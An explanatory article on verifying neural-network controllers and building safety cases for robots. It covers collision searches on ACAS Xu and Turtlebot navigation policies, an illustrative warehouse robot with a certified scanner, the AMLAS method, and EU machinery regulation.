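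1. Divide all collision situations, meaning those with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, into small regions.
2. For each region, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the network on every grid point and keep the points where it really gives that advice.
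4. Repeat until no points remain, in which case the region is unreachable, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. In that case there is a complete path to a collision.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, but the search still found collisions, usually in under a minute. The collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

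Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only for limited speeds. One proof covers any permitted intruder speed but requires the system's own aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. They found a collision in the original system with its own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. The proofs could also miss a collision, because they check for one only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each come 2,000 feet closer in that time, twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

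They also measured how many collisions random simulation would have found. A batch of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the system's original evaluation, produced 17 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 14 batches. In those rare collisions, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so 150 million simulations produced nothing close to the case at 964 feet per second.

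However, neither method gives the collision rate in service. Bak and Tran sampled speeds and angles uniformly from the whole permitted range, and real traffic isn't distributed that way. Their result refutes the claim that the system always prevents collisions with an intruder flying straight, but it doesn't show that the system makes flying more dangerous overall.

### Verified navigation policies

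Robot planners that take only a few distance readings as input are small enough to check with the same tools. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each policy had nine inputs, seven of them LiDAR distances, and two layers of 16 ReLUs, and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Every policy reached its goal in at least 96% of training runs.

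The team then checked each policy for sensor readings at which the robot could safely turn but would instead drive into an obstacle on its next step. They ran this check for obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right, and 752 of the 780 policies failed at least one of the three. The team also ran three checks for endless turning on the spot. Only two policies passed all six checks, and one of them needed twice as much free space as the other before it would move forward.

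The 96% of policies that failed the check may still crash only rarely, because the check allows every combination of readings within its limits, including some that may almost never occur in a real room. But the failures were not only theoretical, since Amir and colleagues reproduced flawed behaviour on a physical robot. Policies with high success rates still had these failures.

In the same study, a standard search method that follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs found 1,421 violations of the collision properties, while verification found 2,126. A team that relied on the search alone would have missed a third of the violations, with no way of knowing it.

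Further training can destroy a property that a policy already had, which matters for software updates. Amir and colleagues checked for this by saving each policy at five stages of training. In the checks on endless turning, it happened 21 times with one training algorithm, 10 times with another and once with the third. Success rates stayed high, so a developer watching only those would not have noticed.

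A single-step check took seconds. Checks over twelve steps usually took hours, and many hit the twelve-hour limit. The longer checks were possible only because the robot turned by exactly the angle between two LiDAR beams, so each turn shifted most readings by one place. Multi-step checks for a robot driving through an unknown room would require a description of how all the readings change as it moves.

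Other tools handle the loop by calculating a set that contains every state the robot could reach. If the set never touches an obstacle, the robot is safe. The calculated set must be at least as large as the true one, and the excess builds up with each step. If uncertainty grows by 5% per step as a result, 10 centimetres becomes 1.15 metres after 50 steps, or five seconds of driving. The set may then overlap a wall that no real path would touch. Manganaris and colleagues report that early closed-loop methods often suffered from large errors of this kind.

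Formal verification was still a young field for mobile robots in 2026, and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* calls it underexplored. The paper's method calculates the range of commands that a policy can output when its sensor readings are off by up to a set amount. This takes more computing as the policy's network grows, so the paper uses a small network. If the range is narrow, sensor noise within that limit won't make the robot swerve, but the commands could still be bad ones.

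### How far the tools scale

An annual competition tracks the state of the art in neural network verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 30, with networks of about 100 to 138 million parameters. The 2026 problems still include ACAS Xu, and the rules allow the tools 116 seconds for each property. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days.

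A LiDAR planner like the Jackal's, with about 56,000 parameters, is well within this range of sizes, but size has little bearing on what a proof establishes. Verifying the network with 138 million parameters means checking whether small changes to the pixels of a given photograph can change its label. The equivalent for a robot would be a proof that it still brakes for one particular pedestrian in one particular image when the camera adds a little noise.

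Rounding also remains a problem. Many tools reason about exact numbers, while the robot's computer rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. In borderline cases, rounding can decide whether a property holds. Ladner and colleagues tightened the 2026 rules so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it works without any tolerance on a fixed software set-up. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on other set-ups. Developers therefore need to check the network in the form that will run on the robot.

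The verifiers can have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the tool that came second in 2026, over two months, which makes such checks even more useful.

The main difficulty in verifying planners that steer by camera is defining the set of inputs a proof should cover, and faster tools won't remove it. An engineer can define "every distance reading below half a metre", but nobody has a formula for "every image that contains a person", so nobody can prove that the robot stops for all such images.

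## Building the safety case for a deployed robot

Nobody can prove that a learned planner will stop for every person, so engineers often design robots whose safety case doesn't need that proof. A simpler device protects people, and the planner only has to get the robot to its destination. The example below is invented and uses round numbers, but the design is common in warehouses.

### An illustrative warehouse robot

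The robot carries bins through one hall at up to 1 metre per second. The safety case's top claim is that, in this hall, the robot's risk of injuring someone is acceptably low and it damages goods or racks on at most one run in 1,000.

The operating domain is a dry, level concrete floor. Only trained adults on foot may enter, and the case assumes they walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second. Forklifts may not enter. The hall has no glass partitions, nothing hangs over the robots' routes below the height of their loads, and the robots charge in a fenced bay.

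A *safety scanner*, a LiDAR certified for protecting people, sweeps a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor. If anything enters a strip ahead of the robot, called the *protective field*, a separate safety controller overrides the planner and brakes. With the delay and braking assumed in earlier sections, a robot at full speed needs 2.5 metres to stop before it meets someone walking straight at it. The designer adds 30 centimetres, which makes the field 2.8 metres long. At half speed, the field shrinks to 1.6 metres so that the robot can approach a shelf.

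| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a person | It is at rest before contact with anyone who enters its path beyond the field | Scanner certificate; brake tests with a full load | Braking of at least 0.87 m/s²; a leg crosses the scanner's plane |
| Planner interferes with a stop | No planner output can delay or cancel braking | Circuit review; tests with the planner crashed or demanding full speed | The safety controller measures speed itself |
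| Person steps out just ahead | Barriers or a lower speed limit prevent a harmful impact | Site survey; tests with a dummy | Barriers stay in place |
| Robot crushes someone at the charger | Opening the gate stops every robot in the bay | Gate switch tests | Nobody climbs the fence |
| Robot hits goods or racks | At most one run in 1,000 does damage | 3,000 clean runs on routes drawn at random from the order log | Future orders and layouts resemble past ones |

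Only the last row gives evidence about how well the planner drives. That evidence supports the claim at 95% confidence, based on the calculation for collision-free trials.

The evidence about the scanner is much stronger. A typical scanner is certified to performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Certifiers calculate this figure from how often the circuit's parts fail and what share of those failures the scanner detects and responds to by stopping the robot. Showing the same by driving would take about three million hours without such a failure, or 340 years for one robot.

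The robot also has an emergency stop, a red button wired to the same brakes. It is a poor main defence because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and the robot travels a metre every second until they do.

With this design, the planner mainly affects how often the robot stops. If it triggers the scanner 6 times an hour and each stop takes 10 seconds, the robot loses a minute an hour. A planner that keeps heading towards people might trigger it 120 times and lose 20 minutes.

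The planner still affects safety. Every stop relies on the brakes working, and a robot that often passes close to people gives them more chances to step into its path when it is too close to brake in time. Frequent stops also tempt the operator to shorten the protective field. The stop count therefore belongs in the safety case as well as in the productivity figures.

### Objects outside the scanner's plane

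A scanner at ankle height detects legs and pallets. It misses a tabletop, the raised forks of a parked truck, and the head and arms of someone bending into the aisle from behind a rack. It can also miss a glass door. The certificate doesn't cover these misses, because its failure rate includes only faults in the device, and a scanner whose light passes through a door is working properly. A scanner that senses a single flat plane could also miss chains and gates, the obstacles in Waymo's 2025 recall.

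The planner can use depth cameras to avoid such objects, but the safety claim for them then depends on the planner. A planner that damages a rack once in 1,000 runs may be acceptable, but one that injures a worker that often is not. To protect people, the designer could add a second certified scanner at a different height, or keep the robot low enough to pass under whatever the first one misses. Many warehouse robots are already low for other reasons, but they lose this advantage when they pick up a tall load.

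The cheapest remedy is to exclude these objects from the operating domain by banning overhanging goods and putting opaque strips on any glass at scanner height. Someone then has to check that the hall still matches the description of that domain.

### People who step in too close

Suppose a worker steps out from between two racks, 40 centimetres ahead of the robot while it is travelling at full speed. The robot covers 20 centimetres before the brakes act and brakes over the remaining 20, so it hits the worker at about 0.77 metres per second even though the scanner, controller and brakes all work perfectly.

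At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would stop within 23 centimetres, but it would take 80 seconds instead of 40 to travel a 40-metre aisle. The robot would still hit someone who stepped out 10 centimetres ahead. Where the layout permits, barriers at the gaps between racks work better because they force people to enter the aisle further from the robot.

If a speed limit applies only near the gaps and the planner's map determines where, the map becomes part of the safety system, because an error in it can cause an injury. A limit throughout the hall makes the robot slower but is much easier to justify in the safety case.

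### When stopping is dangerous

The whole design depends on a stopped robot being safe, which is not always true. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and one that is 1.3 metres tall can hit someone 1.3 metres away. A four-legged robot that loses power on a staircase may tumble down it. A delivery robot crossing a 7-metre road at 1 metre per second is exposed to traffic for 7 seconds, and if its scanner stops it halfway, it is left standing in a lane.

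These robots need a different safe action, such as crouching, walking to a landing or finishing the crossing. But the action works only if the balance or navigation software still works, and that software may be the learned part. The safety case then has to use evidence about a neural network to support a claim about people's safety, and test runs can't realistically demonstrate a rate as low as one dangerous failure per million hours.

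Designers can avoid some of this. A walking robot can work inside a fence, or keep people further away than its own height. A delivery robot can wait until the road is clear for the whole crossing. The safety case for the learned part matters most where these measures aren't possible.

### Making a case for the learned part

The most developed method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and if a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

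AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from a fixed dataset. A planner trained by reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because its own actions determine what data it gets. Imrie and colleagues therefore replaced the datasets in the third stage with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. Questions about the data become questions about the simulator. For the warehouse robot, the team would ask whether the simulator reproduces worn brakes and includes half-empty racks as well as full ones.

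A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the planner. In the delivery-vehicle example from the first section, the planner was rejected because of this team's trials near the obstacle. The team also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used a program to check it against the requirements. The model gave a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal, a 5.8% chance of a collision and an average of 17.5 steps in hazardous zones, all within the limits. The vehicle therefore passed the formal check even though it failed the same team's targeted trials, probably because the model averaged over random starting positions, few of which were close to the obstacle.

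*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers AI more broadly, including systems built on large language models. It provides a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence, with templates for combining them. One type is the comparative argument that a system is no worse than what it replaces. A warehouse could use this argument for a new planner, but only if the old one had an acceptable record in the same hall. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so the templates' value for a moving machine has yet to be shown.

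For robots and cars that follow spoken or written instructions, the instruction itself may be an additional hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for road vehicles controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and text as input and output driving actions. The paper extends the usual hazard analysis to list safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, and provides one argument template for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. Both are necessary because a car could satisfy the first by ignoring every instruction.

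Applying the method to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, produces a clearly structured safety argument but no new measurement of how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. Whether an instruction is safe also depends on the scene. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty yard and potentially fatal with someone behind the car, so the evidence would have to cover combinations of instructions and scenes.

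More thorough methods also leave the transfer from simulation to hardware unsolved. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies, including a robot for grasping space debris. Its developers had formal requirements, proofs, runtime monitoring and results from tests with deliberately injected faults, but the comparison still lists this transfer as an open problem.

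### What regulators asked for

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met robotics researchers and developers in Manchester. The bodies covered workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, aviation and the environment. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what these bodies wanted to see in a safety case for an autonomous inspection robot.

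Several of the participants' requests fit the warehouse design closely. They wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They wanted the safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. They also expected proof that an operator can intervene, and simulation combined with physical tests that start in restricted areas.

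The group discussing nuclear inspection advised limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and using hardware to compensate for software errors. The rail group pointed out that a robot beside a track has to deal with trespassers, whom human operators often handle better. The rail group also complained that the lack of established standards for autonomous robots makes approval harder.

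This is useful evidence of what regulators ask about, but it comes from a one-day workshop rather than a survey. The answers are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the number of participants behind each view. The report shows that independence needs testing, but it sets no thresholds, so a developer can't tell from it how many tests are enough.

### What European law requires

The main law for a warehouse robot sold in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive applies. Sellers can continue after that date to sell machines that were already on the market under the directive.

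The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and hazardous obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, they also need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while that function is inactive. The instructions must describe the intended travel and working areas, which are part of the operating domain.

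Emergency stops may supplement other protective measures but not replace them. Machines are exempt from the emergency-stop rule if a stop would not lessen the risk. When a machine travels, separate braking requirements apply instead of the stop rules. Braking must keep the machine safe on every floor and slope, and with every load, that the manufacturer allows. A two-legged robot that falls when it loses power is therefore not automatically illegal, but its manufacturer has to show another way of controlling the risk.

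The strictest procedure applies to safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A third party must assess these, as the European Parliament's summary confirms. Manufacturers can assess ordinary person-detecting devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A machine outside the listed categories needs only the manufacturer's own assessment.

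It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term, and that most machine learning in use is fixed in this way. The ambiguity matters little for the illustrative robot, whose safety function is performed by a conventional scanner, but it matters a lot for a robot that relies on a learned camera system to detect people. If a manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the planner to avoid people, the planner is also performing a safety function.

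In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

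The Omnibus also narrows what the AI Act counts as a safety function, excluding software intended only for automation or convenience. But a component is still a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. This probably includes the balance controller of a robot that could fall on someone, but arguably not a planner whose failures only cause stops.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that taking machinery out of the Act leaves workers' protection uncertain until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record to show why. Their criticism of the delay is fair, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to the same date, so the change for machinery is not the only cause.

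The Machinery Regulation partly addresses record-keeping. From January 2027, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep the data for a year. But the data are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so this rule gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them. The rule also may not cover fixed networks, because "self-evolving behaviour" is undefined.

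Standards provide the technical detail. ISO 3691-4, whose second edition dates from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and was revised in 2025. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, and ISO later began a revision to extend it to service robots. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a standard can presume that it meets a law's requirements only if the Official Journal lists the standard for that law, so before January 2027 manufacturers need to check both the latest edition and the listing.

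### Confirmation bias and independent review

A team writing a safety case is trying to show that its robot is safe, so it may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case had missed key dangers.

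A method can build in the same bias toward supporting evidence. The procedure that Yu and colleagues propose searches the system's documents for support for each detailed safety goal. They say that the goals can reveal unmet requirements, but the procedure has no step that looks for evidence against a goal.

The usual reply is independent review, which exposed the delivery vehicle's failures. Reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In Imrie and colleagues' printed formulas for their formal check, the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The published results make sense only with the codes the right way round, so this is probably an error in the text, but the same mistake in the check itself could let a dangerous robot pass.

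AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so even an independent verification team will miss a hazard that nobody listed if it tests only those requirements. For the warehouse robot, it would be worth giving outsiders a day in the hall to try to make the robot hit a test dummy.

### Assumptions that nobody checks

The illustrative case assumes dry floors, working brakes, intact barriers and no forklifts. A case that leaves these assumptions unstated can still look convincing long after they stop being true, and stating them helps only if someone also keeps checking that they hold.

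Some of the safety case's assumptions are easy to monitor. The safety controller can record the deceleration at every stop and take the robot out of service if it falls below 0.9 metres per second squared, just above the minimum assumed in the case. A sensor at the hall entrance can stop the robots when a forklift drives in. Neither check detects a wet patch before a robot brakes on it.

Other assumptions have to be checked by people. For example, the robot can't report a new glass door that its scanner fails to detect, so someone has to walk the routes and look. The safety case should state who does this, how often, and what happens to the robots if that person misses an inspection.

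### Updates and staged release

A safety case describes one version of a robot, but software changes quickly. Lee and colleagues consider this a basic problem for AI systems that depend on another company's model, because the supplier may change it without telling the system's owner. Changes are easier to control in a warehouse robot with a fixed network on board, but its maker will still want to improve the planner.

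The warehouse design limits how much evidence has to be replaced when the planner changes. A new planner invalidates the 3,000 runs behind the claim about goods and racks, but the evidence about the scanner remains valid, provided the update can't change the protective field, the speed limit or the brakes. Engineers have to check that condition at every update. The European Machinery Regulation will help with record-keeping, since it requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

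The operator can then rebuild the missing evidence with less damage by releasing the planner in stages. Suppose the site has 20 robots that each make 100 runs a day, and a new planner damages something on 1% of runs. It would cause about 20 incidents on the first day if installed on the whole fleet, but about two if installed on only two robots. Even with two robots, there is an 87% chance that at least one incident would occur that day and alert the operator. If the planner is good, the two robots need 15 days to complete 3,000 clean runs.

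Releasing an update in stages is reasonable when the planner can only damage goods, because the scanner protects people during the trial. If a two-legged robot's learned balance controller is all that stops it from falling on someone, the same staged release would put staff at risk while the update is being tested, so the first stages have to take place behind a fence.
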